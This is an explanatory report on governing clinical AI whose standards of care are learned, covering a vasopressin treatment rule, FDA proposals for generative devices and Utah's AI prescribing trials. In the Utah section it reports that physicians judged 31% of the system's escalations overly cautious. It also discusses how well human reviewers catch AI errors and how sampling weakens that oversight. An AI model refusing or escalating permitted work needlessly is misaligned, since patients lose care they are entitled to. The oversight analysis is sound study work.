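# Governing clinical AI that learns its standards of care

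## What a learned clinical standard is and why it cannot be fully specified in advance

Clinical AI is software that takes in information about a patient or a medical question and returns something that bears on care, such as a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a dose. In older systems, programmers wrote out the medical knowledge, and a reviewer could read it. Many newer systems learn part of it from data. The result is a learned standard, a criterion for good care that comes from records, texts or feedback instead of a written specification. Nobody can list in advance everything such a system will recommend, which is awkward for the regulators, medical bodies and hospitals responsible for the care. One common proposal is to write principles for the system, then train and check it against them. Whether written principles make the system behave as clinicians and patients want is an open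 question, and many practical choices about governing these systems depend on the answer.

### Three kinds of learned standard

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure that follows an infection. Doctors treat it first with norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. Guidelines suggest considering vasopressin when blood pressure stays low, but trials offer little evidence on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied this question using the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which software works out which actions lead to the highest total score. They divided each hospital stay into hours and described the patient in each hour by 14 changing measurements plus fixed facts such as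 age. For each hour, the software had to choose whether to start vasopressin. This produced a treatment rule, which matches a patient's condition to a recommended treatment (researchers in reinforcement learning call this a policy). When applied to the records of 10,217 patients elsewhere, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, compared with the 31% in whom clinicians had started it.

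The California records are the training data, the examples a system learns from. The score is the reward, and people chose it. It combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a blood marker of tissues short of oxygen). In *ABC'S of AI*, which uses the study to teach clinicians how to read such work, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) give two of the weights as −20 for a death and +1 for a cut in the norepinephrine dose. They warn that the small rewards recur hour after hour and can outweigh the penalty for a death.

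The software discounted future rewards and penalties by a factor of 0.99 an hour, so one that falls at 120 hours, where the records stop, counts for about 30% of its full value (0.99^120). If the penalty for a death falls then, it counts for about 6 points in the first hour's decision, and seven early dose cuts outweigh it. Patients whose care happened to match the learned rule died less often (adjusted odds ratio 0.81), which suggests that the rule doesn't trade lives for lower doses, though this is an association in old records, not a trial result. Still, the learned standard depends partly on numbers that a few people picked, and Murray and colleagues note that these numbers were not empirically calibrated.

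A learned standard can also enter medicine through treatment guidelines. The panel that turns evidence into recommendations for a medical body may have an AI system find the studies, extract their results and draft the wording. *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence* lists literature review among the lower-risk jobs that language-model tools already do, and gives the product OpenEvidence as an example. If a panel asked such a tool about vasopressin, the tool would find conflicting evidence. Pooled randomized trials of vasopressin-type drugs show at best a small effect on deaths (relative risk 0.95, with an interval that includes no effect), while the study of hospital records shows a large one. A system that gives records a lot of weight will draft a stronger recommendation than one that favours trials. The learned standard in this case is how much weight to give each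 kind of evidence, and it affects every hospital that follows the guideline, even though the doctors treating patients there never see it.

A language model learns its standard for a good answer partly from feedback. It first learns to predict text. Then people, or another model, compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Suppose a patient writes that his new headache is probably just stress. If the raters tended to prefer warm replies, the model may have learned to give more weight to calming him than to getting him examined, even though nobody chose that priority.

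### Foundation models, and systems that change

Most makers of medical chatbots build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to another company, rather than train a language model from scratch. According to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for its advisers, the datasets behind such models are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them, and material irrelevant to a clinical question can still shape the answer. So a hospital's chatbot may carry standards from the original training text, the supplier's raters, and whatever medical training the product's maker added.

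A learned standard can be locked or adaptive. A locked system stays the same until someone replaces it, while an adaptive one changes as it receives new data. The vasopressin rule is locked. It was learned from a fixed set of records and would not change during use at the bedside. Its standard is as unwritten as an adaptive system's, but it stays the same while people examine it.

The distinction between locked products and those that change is slightly less clear for generative products. A locked language model can answer the same question differently twice, because generation usually involves chance. A product can also change without its maker changing anything. The National Law Review points out that an update to the supplier's model could affect the performance of a device already in use. Regulators can use a predetermined change control plan for changes that a maker foresees, but the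 plan can't include a change that the maker discovers only afterwards.

### Rules, standards and principles

People who want to constrain such a system can word the constraint in roughly three ways, which lead to different results in cases nobody anticipated.

A rule fixes the answer in advance, such as dose X at weight Y, so others can check and dispute it. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their learned rule with several simple ones, including "start vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute". Murray and colleagues objected that 0.7 was too late to be a clinically relevant comparison and proposed 0.25. This is a useful argument, and it is possible because the rule states an explicit threshold. But a rule gives the same answer whether or not it fits the patient. A patient who has retained fifteen litres of fluid weighs fifteen kilograms more than usual,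 so a weight-based dose rises accordingly, and nothing in the rule flags the problem.

A standard reads more like "act as a competent clinician would". It covers the swollen patient even though nobody anticipated him. But somebody has to exercise judgement on the spot, and reasonable people will disagree afterwards about whether they judged well. Much of intensive care already works this way. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), describes guidelines as broad algorithms within which care remains individual. The FDA seems to be leaning towards standards too. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency has floated a "competency-based approach", and the tests under discussion include whether a device recognises an urgent situation and explains its uncertainty.

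A principle, such as "put long-term wellbeing before reassurance", ranks one good above another without naming an action. Principles apply most widely, covering the man with the headache and thousands of conversations that no author of rules would get to, but they also settle the least. This one does not specify how much worry a small risk justifies, so a chatbot that sent every patient with a headache to the emergency department could arguably be following it. The ranking can also be wrong for some patients, since reassurance may be most of what medicine can still offer someone who is dying. Clinical constitutions, the written sets of values that some developers use to train and check a model, face both problems.

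A learned treatment rule fits none of these forms neatly. Like a written rule, it returns a definite answer for every patient, even one unlike any in its training data. But nobody can read it as they would a written rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how much each measurement contributed to the recommendations, which helps clinicians see what drives them but does not give them the rule itself. Being both rigid and unreadable makes a learned rule poorly suited to unforeseen cases.

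### Why no specification covers every case

Economists and lawyers call a contract incomplete when it leaves out situations that later arise. Nearly every contract of any length is incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything and because spelling out even what they do foresee costs more than it's worth. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI. A reward or a written instruction resembles a contract between designer and system, and it has gaps for the same reasons. Agreements between people mostly work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. Courts read in implied terms, and employees learn from custom what the job description left out. A system that pursues its reward has no access to this outside structure unless someone provides it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on building AI that can interpret an incomplete agreement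 as people do, using the law and culture around it.

The vasopressin reward is a good example of such a contract. It had no term for a patient's request not to escalate treatment, and no separate term for the harm vasopressin can do by restricting blood flow to the fingers or bowel, though an intensive-care doctor would know to consider both without being told.

Designers can't fully specify a clinical standard in advance because there are too many situations to cover. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) describe a clinical AI task along eight dimensions, including the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and how much authority the system has. These give billions of combinations, and they claim that validation in one provides minimal evidence about another. The count surely overstates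 the work, since many combinations never occur and many others differ in ways that don't matter. The claim about evidence rests on the structure of their framework, not on an experiment, and taken literally it would make medical education impossible too. But even a much smaller number of combinations would be too many to write an instruction for each. Free text adds to the difficulty, because a patient can type in a mixture of symptoms, drugs and worries that no developer has ever seen.

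Another obstacle, which seems more important for treatment rules, is that medicine lacks the knowledge needed to write them. Nobody knows the right moment to start vasopressin, for example, and more careful drafting would not supply the answer. This is why the software learns from records. If experts could write the rule down, a hospital would hardly need the software.

### How far the argument carries over to medicine

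Medicine seems unusually well equipped to fill gaps in its written standards. A doctor facing a case that no guideline covers can draw on years of apprenticeship, advice from colleagues, and negligence law, which judges doctors by what a competent practitioner would have done. Few contracts have as much background to draw on when their terms leave a gap. A language model trained on medical text has presumably absorbed a good part of this background, at least the part that people write down.

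Records show what clinicians did but very little about why. The vasopressin software did not have the source of the infection or the culture results, though a doctor at the bedside might well act on both. Software also isn't subject to the pressures that keep doctors within professional norms, such as the risk of losing a licence. And when a doctor fills a gap badly, the error affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a widely used system can repeat the same error at every hospital that runs it.

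Professional norms also fill gaps differently from place to place. In the California hospitals, clinicians typically added vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while in a Pennsylvania health system they typically added it at 0.6. Sicker patients may explain some of this fourfold difference, but its size suggests that local habit explains much of it. A system that learned to imitate clinicians would learn a blend of these habits.

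The vasopressin rule recommends the drug almost three times as often as clinicians gave it, and it was not meant to imitate them. The analogy with contracts is weaker here, because an employee who fills a gap the way custom suggests has done what the employer wanted, while people build a learned treatment rule partly in the hope of improving on custom. Medicine has unusually many of the gap-fillers that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI to use. A system ought to follow them on patients' wishes and obvious harms, but it may be right to depart from them on the timing of a drug, and then someone has to decide whether the departure is an improvement or a mistake.

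### Who can compel what

That someone is seldom a single institution. A regulator has the strongest powers, because it can keep a device off the market or order it withdrawn. But FDA oversight covers only products that meet the legal definition of a device, and the duties fall on the device's maker. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's August proposals, explains that the maker would have to evaluate the finished device, including its foundation model, while the foundation model's developer could choose whether to file information with the agency. The proposals, set out in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, are open for comment until October 19, 2026, and create no requirements. They also leave aside whether the agency's existing legal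 powers would be enough. Covington notes that after FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the key guidance took years to arrive.

Professional bodies mostly rely on persuasion. The American Medical Association has adopted principles for AI in health care, and Citeline's *AMA Establishes Principles For 'Augmented Intelligence'* reports that it is also pressing for national policy, as you would expect from an organisation that can't bind developers itself. Licensing boards can discipline a doctor who follows a bad recommendation, but they have no such power over the software. Guideline panels can't compel anyone, but they have a lot of influence because hospitals copy their recommendations into protocols.

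Hospitals probably have more power than they use. A hospital decides whether to buy a system, which staff may use it and for which patients. It can also set conditions in the purchase contract and switch the system off the same day. It usually can't inspect the model or retrain it. The developer has that control. It chooses the training data and sets the reward, so it makes many of the decisions about good care before any of the other bodies has seen the product. The developer has less power over its own supplier, and gets notice of model changes and access to safety information only if it has negotiated for them in the contract.

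A body that takes on such a system works in roughly this order. It decides what the system may do and who reviews the output, and finds out what clinicians and patients want from it. It turns those wishes into principles, judges the treatment rules and guideline evidence that the system produces, has the principles built in, and tests the result before release. After release, it must control updates, monitor the system, and stop it if necessary.

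## Deciding what the system may do, who reviews it and which law applies

### Stating the intended use

A hospital or medical body should start by writing down the system's intended use: what task it does, who uses it, for which patients, and which cases it must not handle. Regulators authorise a device only for its intended use, but the statement is useful even when no regulator requires one, because it settles many later questions, including which law applies and who is competent to review the output. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that a credible route into practice has to connect the output to a defined user, a clinical decision, the action that follows and a measurable outcome. A statement such as "supports sepsis care" is too vague because it doesn't specify any of these.

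A usable statement for the vasopressin rule might be that it advises intensive-care physicians, hour by hour, whether to start vasopressin in adults with septic shock who already receive norepinephrine. The excluded cases would include patients who have asked for no further escalation and patients with failing blood flow to the fingers or bowel, since the reward had no separate term for either problem. Exclusions like these address gaps in the learned standard without retraining the system. The hospital only has to know where the gaps are and avoid using the system for those patients.

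An exclusion works only if somebody can tell that it applies. Since around New Year 2026, Utah has let Doctronic's AI system handle renewals of patients' existing prescriptions. The system's list of about 190 drugs leaves out injectables and controlled substances, which is easy to enforce because every request names the drug. Exclusions that depend on the patient are harder to enforce. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a full health record with the dispensing record that the system can use when it doesn't have one. The dispensing record doesn't reliably show new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Any of these could make a renewal unsafe, and patients may not volunteer them. Writing "not for pregnant patients" in a statement of intended use therefore does little unless the system asks and the patient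 answers correctly, or somebody checks the full health record.

### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contains a framework for comparing products on two axes once their intended uses are clear. The first axis is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: non-directive information, action-directing output, action under a health professional's supervision, and full autonomy. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

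The axes are independent. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that works for device makers, reports several of the agency's examples. Among systems that only give advice, one that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy sits low on the grid, while one that advises on adjusting long-acting insulin sits high. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat sits below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

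Three products show how the placement works:

- A calculator that gives a family doctor a patient's risk of a heart attack is at the informational end. A wrong figure might leave someone untreated for years, but the doctor has other information and plenty of time to notice, so the consequence is probably moderate.
- The vasopressin rule, if a hospital used it at the bedside, would direct an action, because its output is to start a drug this hour or not. The patients are in shock, so the consequence of a bad recommendation is severe.
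- Doctronic's system begins as supervised action, with a physician approving every renewal, and is due to become autonomous later. It has no single position on the consequence axis, because some drugs on its list are much more dangerous than others to renew by mistake. A cautious body would place it by its worst drug, or split the list and place each class separately.

Lenz compares the axes to an international standard for device risk, ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Her reasoning is that as software becomes more autonomous, oversight falls and a wrong output becomes more likely to do harm. It helps to write this out:

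expected harm per output = p × (1 − c) × s

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that somebody catches before they affect the patient, and s is the average harm from a wrong output that nobody catches in time. Making a system more autonomous mainly lowers c and need not change p. Who uses the system also mainly affects c. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, reports that the FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

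The formula also shows a weakness in the grid. A product labelled "supervised" is about as risky as an autonomous one if the supervising clinician catches almost none of its errors. A body that places a product in the "supervised" column is therefore making a claim about c and ought to have some evidence for it.

Covington points out that the FDA also hasn't explained how much evidence each region of the grid would call for, or how the regions relate to the three existing classes of medical device. For now, the grid is good for ranking products against one another but gives little indication of what testing they need.

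### How a conversation moves along the axis

A chatbot can change its position on the grid during a conversation. The man from the previous section, who thinks his headache is stress, begins by asking what causes headaches. The chatbot only provides information, listing some common causes. He adds that the pain came on suddenly and that he takes a blood thinner, and asks which cause fits best. The chatbot picks tension. He asks whether he can wait until after the weekend, and the chatbot replies that waiting seems reasonable. It has now directed an action, and if he is bleeding into his brain, the consequence could be death. Each reply went only a little further than the one before, but a maker's description of the product as "general health information" would fit only the first.

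The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum and has asked how it should assess tools that become more or less directive. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, it has also asked whether a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" should lower the risk rating of an answer that otherwise directs an action. Innolitics reads the FDA's paper as having already answered no. That seems right, since a patient told he can wait until Monday has little reason to call his doctor on Saturday. The safer course is to rate a conversational product by how directive a plausible conversation could become, and to write its intended use to match.

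The FDA also counts needless escalation as a safety concern, so making the chatbot as cautious as possible doesn't solve the problem. Unnecessary emergency visits expose patients to costs and tests, and take staff away from people who need them.

### What counts as a device

The FDA oversees an AI product only if it is a medical device, so the first legal issue in the United States is whether the product is one. The agency can have authority over a clinical product without having authority over the general-purpose language model it is built on.

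Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA updated its guidance on that exclusion in January 2026. Its criteria include whether the software supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A tool that shows a doctor the guideline passages behind its suggestion could meet both. The vasopressin rule probably couldn't, because its output is an instruction and a physician can't check it step by step. If this reading is right, learned standards will fall under device law more often than written ones because nobody can read them. The exclusion is also little help to makers of products that advise patients directly, since it depends on a professional being able to check the advice.

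Device law offers almost no precedent for generative products. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. It says a language model conducts UpDoc's conversation while a fixed protocol makes the clinical decisions. The two accounts may differ only over whether this design counts as a generative device. Either way, the design is a useful example because it limits the learned part of the product to conversation and keeps the standard of care in a form that people can read.

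Much of the software that affects care falls outside device review. This includes administrative tools and general-purpose chatbots, even when people ask the chatbots about symptoms. The glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and says it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A pilot called TEMPO also gives some companies a temporary exemption, which lets them collect real-world data without the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

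Whether the law regulates a tool as a medical device depends more on its purpose and design than on how dangerous it is. The man with the headache is quite likely typing into a product that no device regulator has examined. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, described commercial chatbots to MedTech Dive as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. A hospital that reviews only authorised devices would miss some of the riskiest tools its staff and patients use.

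### Law outside the United States, and the law of practice

Other jurisdictions also start from the purpose the maker or supplier gives the product. In the European Union, software with a medical purpose falls under the device regulations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI devices that need approval from an outside assessor. The EU has since postponed those duties, so for now the device regulations are the main rules that apply. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency applies device law to clinical software. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration doesn't treat a general-purpose model as a device unless its supplier gives it a medical purpose, but a company that turns the model into a clinical product takes on a device maker's duties. In each of these places, a hospital that adapts a general-purpose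 model for clinical work should check whether the law now treats it as a manufacturer.

In the United States, an AI system that prescribes is subject both to device law, which covers products, and to the law on who may practise medicine, which is mainly set by the states. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, that Utah officials waived the requirements, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A state can't waive federal law, so Utah's trials presumably continue only as long as the FDA chooses not to act. When the trials began, the agency said the matter was outside its purview. A former chief counsel of the FDA, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, thought the agency might keep deferring to the state or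 might eventually decide that the system needed authorisation.

### Utah's trials of autonomous prescribing

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from state rules for one to three years while it tests a product that existing law doesn't accommodate well. Under the Doctronic agreement, a patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the system checks their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a patient on a drug or change a treatment plan.

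In Doctronic's Utah pilot, human oversight of AI prescription renewals shrinks in stages. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The launch terms required this for the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company is to check 10% of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three.

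The state published the first five months of results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those escalations were overly cautious.

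These figures mean that the system and the first physician agreed in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). Before launch, Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, which the company had reviewed itself. The two figures measure different things, so the earlier one could still be accurate, but the gap shows how little a result from one task reveals about another. A body should therefore ask for evidence on the intended use it plans to approve.

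The 97% figure also warrants some caution. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the Office of a serious incident. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, which the Office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because the company was to measure most outcomes in later phases. So far the trial has shown that physicians usually accept the system's recommendations while they are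 still checking every one, but it hasn't tested the system acting autonomously.

### What happened to the list of drugs

The trial's main safeguard, apart from the physicians, is its list of permitted drugs. Clinical experts licensed in Utah reviewed the list before launch and had several drugs removed. Critics still wanted the state to require access to each patient's full health record. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decided to recommend that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share the record.

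The Office had some good arguments for this. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people with the most to gain. Pharmacists in most states can already give an emergency refill from dispensing history alone. Patients who stop taking their drugs because they can't get a renewal also come to harm. But the Office conceded that its comparisons were imperfect, since a pharmacist has the patient at the counter and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's system deals with.

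The Office's other argument, that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most, is weaker. The same memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also proposes requiring current laboratory results on file for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which raise the risk of bleeding, and a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. The list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the state's own advisers wanted laboratory results for several drugs on it.

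Members of Utah's boards of medicine and pharmacy had raised these concerns in public. The Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it had started, and in April 2026 it asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, but it set up a joint working group with the board and later dropped two drugs from the list. It would have been easier to consult the board before the trial started.

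Utah seems to have applied that lesson to its next trial. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health, whose app began prescribing acne treatments in October 2026, met the licensing board before it got approval, and that the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it issues new prescriptions, but its scope is much narrower. It covers eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. On the FDA's grid, it is higher on activity and lower on consequence than Doctronic's, which is a sensible tradeoff.

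The state approved two more trials at the same time. August AI will refill existing prescriptions for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists the laws Utah has agreed not to enforce against Expect Fitness, including parts of the state's medical, pharmacy and physical therapy practice acts. Both companies need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight.

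Pressure to widen a system's scope starts early. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary on the trial by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello, who warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first faced. If the system's intended use is written down, anyone can see when a proposal goes beyond it.

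### When a reviewing clinician catches errors

Nearly all these arrangements rely, at least at first, on a clinician to check the output. How much protection this gives depends on c, the share of errors the clinician catches. One reason c may be low, which the FDA recognises, is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. Generative products may make this worse because they sound authoritative. Research on the newest systems doesn't yet help much. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical AI that carries out multistep tasks, and found that researchers assessed clinician oversight less consistently than accuracy.

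Utah has published agreement rates, but these can't fill this gap. Suppose that 97 of every 100 recommended renewals are appropriate. A physician who approves everything unread will agree with the system every time and be right 97 times. A physician who stops the three bad renewals and queries a few good ones will have a lower agreement rate. A manager who looked only at agreement would prefer the first physician. It would be better to put known errors into the review queue, with a safeguard that stops any from reaching a patient, and count how many the reviewers find.

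Review is most likely to work when the reviewer has information that the system lacked. An intensive-care doctor considering a recommendation to start vasopressin can look at the patient's fingers, read the culture results and remember what the family said that morning. Doctronic's reviewers instead relied on the information that the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. They asked for more information in 9% of the recommended renewals, so they weren't simply approving everything. But reviewers ask for more only when they suspect that something is missing, and they have little reason to suspect that when the summary is tidy.

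Reviewers also need enough time to check each case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in ordinary clinics, renewal requests often build up in a queue, and a covering clinician approves them with limited attention to recent tests or changes in the patient. It acknowledges that national data on how thorough these reviews are remain scarce. If this description is right, review was often nominal before AI was involved. The Office takes this as a reason not to hold Doctronic to a higher standard than everyone else, which is fair to the company. It is also a reason to doubt that a physician working through a similar queue of AI recommendations would add much protection.

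A learned treatment rule poses a more basic difficulty, because a reviewer can recognise an error only by comparing the output with some idea of the right answer. This is easy with an allergy or an absurd dose, but nobody knows the right time to start vasopressin, and the rule recommends the drug far more often than clinicians have given it. A doctor who overrides the rule whenever it departs from local habit will remove its improvements along with its mistakes, while one who always defers provides no check. Bedside review can catch obvious harms and breaches of a patient's wishes, but whether the rule's departures from custom are any good should be settled with evidence before anyone uses it.

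Physicians' verdicts can also change the system they are checking. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians called some of its escalations overly cautious. The state's office, however, described overcaution in a new system as welcome. With such tuning, a small group of company physicians would be teaching the system how cautious to be, which is part of the standard it learns. A body that oversees such a trial should decide who supplies that feedback.

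### What sampling can and can't detect

As trials progress, reviewers stop checking everything, although a clean record in the early stages isn't very reassuring. If physicians review 250 renewals in a class of drug and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Nolla's physicians review only the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, and if they find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Both figures assume that the reviewers catch every error. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that it makes none in the first 250 (0.999^250). A clean record this short may be enough for acne cream, but it is weak evidence for ending physician review of a blood thinner.

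For the next 400 patients, Nolla's system sends out prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. By the time of either review, many patients will have started the treatment. A 10% sample misses nine in ten isolated errors but is better at finding repeated ones. If the same mistake affects 22 patients in a month, there is roughly a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one of them (1 − 0.9^22). Sampling can therefore protect future patients from a repeated error, provided somebody has the power to suspend the system, but it does little to protect the patient currently being treated. A body that moves from full review to sampling has moved the product into the autonomous category, even if it still employs a physician as the system's supervisor.

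Clinicians who only review AI recommendations may also not maintain the skill that review requires. A physician who has made thousands of renewal decisions can judge a recommendation quickly, but someone who has only approved drafts has had less practice at deciding and might well be worse at spotting a bad recommendation. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer of Intermountain Health, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. He offered this as a reason to adopt AI, but it also means losing many of the people who learned to make these decisions without it. A hospital that relies on review should therefore keep some cases for clinicians to decide unaided.

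### Who answers for harm

Liability tends to fall on whoever made the decision, but the more autonomous the system is, the harder it is to establish who that was. At lower levels of autonomy, ordinary negligence and product law will probably extend to these systems.

When software only informs a clinician, the clinician makes the decision and is responsible for it, much as if they had consulted a textbook. The maker may also be responsible if the product was defective. When software informs a patient directly, there is no clinician to sue, and the maker will probably try to exclude its responsibility in the terms of service.

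When software directs an action, the clinician is still responsible and could look careless afterwards for either following a wrong recommendation or overriding a right one. The hospital may share the blame if it chose the system badly or used it on patients outside its intended use. A written record of why the clinician agreed or disagreed with the recommendation would help everyone involved.

Under supervised action, the physician who approves the output takes responsibility for it. If the physician has only a few seconds for each case, the review is nominal. This is unsafe for patients and unfair to the physician, who is liable for a decision without having had a real chance to make it. A physician asked to supervise this way has good reason to refuse or to ask for fewer cases.

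With full autonomy, no clinician has made the decision, and Utah's experience suggests that who is liable has to be settled in writing before the system starts. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. Yet the company stated in its public terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the launch price of $4 a renewal, most patients' cap would have been $200. These terms seem at odds with the insurance, since a policy pays out only if the company is liable to somebody.

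The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy thought Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. It proposed that the company delete the malpractice waiver, stop denying the doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and lift the cap for claims arising from the trial. Mello had separately found the contract unclear on whether Doctronic would be accountable if prescribing errors injured patients. The state's waiver doesn't settle that question, because it is a promise by regulators not to enforce certain rules, and a patient seeking compensation still needs someone to claim against.

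Nolla's arrangement leaves a similar gap. Its prescriptions each carry a clinician's name, although its chief executive acknowledged that no person writes them. Before agreeing to this, a clinician should find out whether they would be liable for prescriptions they never see.

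## Finding out what clinicians and patients want

A statement of intended use specifies which patients a system serves, but not how the system should weigh one good against another for them. Somebody has to learn that from the people affected. For many treatment decisions the answer is a single number, so it helps to start with those.

### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient may go on to have a stroke, and a drug helps only people who would otherwise have had one. Call the probability p. B is the benefit of treating someone who needs the drug, and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, for example through bleeding. On average, treatment gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H, so it is worth giving when the gain is larger. That condition rearranges to:

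treat if p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. Suppose two patients considering the same drug both have an 18% risk and both put H at 1. The first dreads a stroke and puts B at 9, which gives a threshold of 10%. The second fears a stroke less and puts B at 3, which gives a threshold of 25%. Treatment is worth 0.18 × 9 − 0.82 × 1 = +0.80 for the first patient and 0.18 × 3 − 0.82 × 1 = −0.28 for the second, so only the first should take the drug.

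A system that learns one threshold can't serve both patients. With a threshold of 14%, the average of the two values of B, it recommends the drug to both, and with a threshold of 20% it recommends the drug to neither. Any single threshold will deny treatment to some patients like the first, give it to some like the second, or do both. More records wouldn't help, because even an accurate average can be wrong for each patient. The system has to take each patient's own values as an input, or report the 18% and leave the comparison to the patient and doctor. The vasopressin rule does neither. Its −20 for a death and +1 for a dose cut play much the same role as B and H, and the researchers fixed them for every patient before training began.

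Doctors and patients often set different thresholds for acceptable risk. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies that compared the two groups. In a Canadian study of 363 physicians and 50 patients, patients would accept a 20% risk of low rectal cancer regrowing within five years to avoid a major operation, while physicians would accept 5%. The review concludes that patients generally tolerate more risk, or less benefit, than physicians do, but not all of its figures fit that conclusion. In a Dutch study of endometrial cancer, surgery alone stopped being acceptable at a recurrence rate of 10% for physicians and 2% for patients. A hospital therefore has to ask its patients, because it can't work out their threshold by shifting its doctors' threshold in a known direction.

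### Five ways of asking

| Method | Who answers | What they do | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
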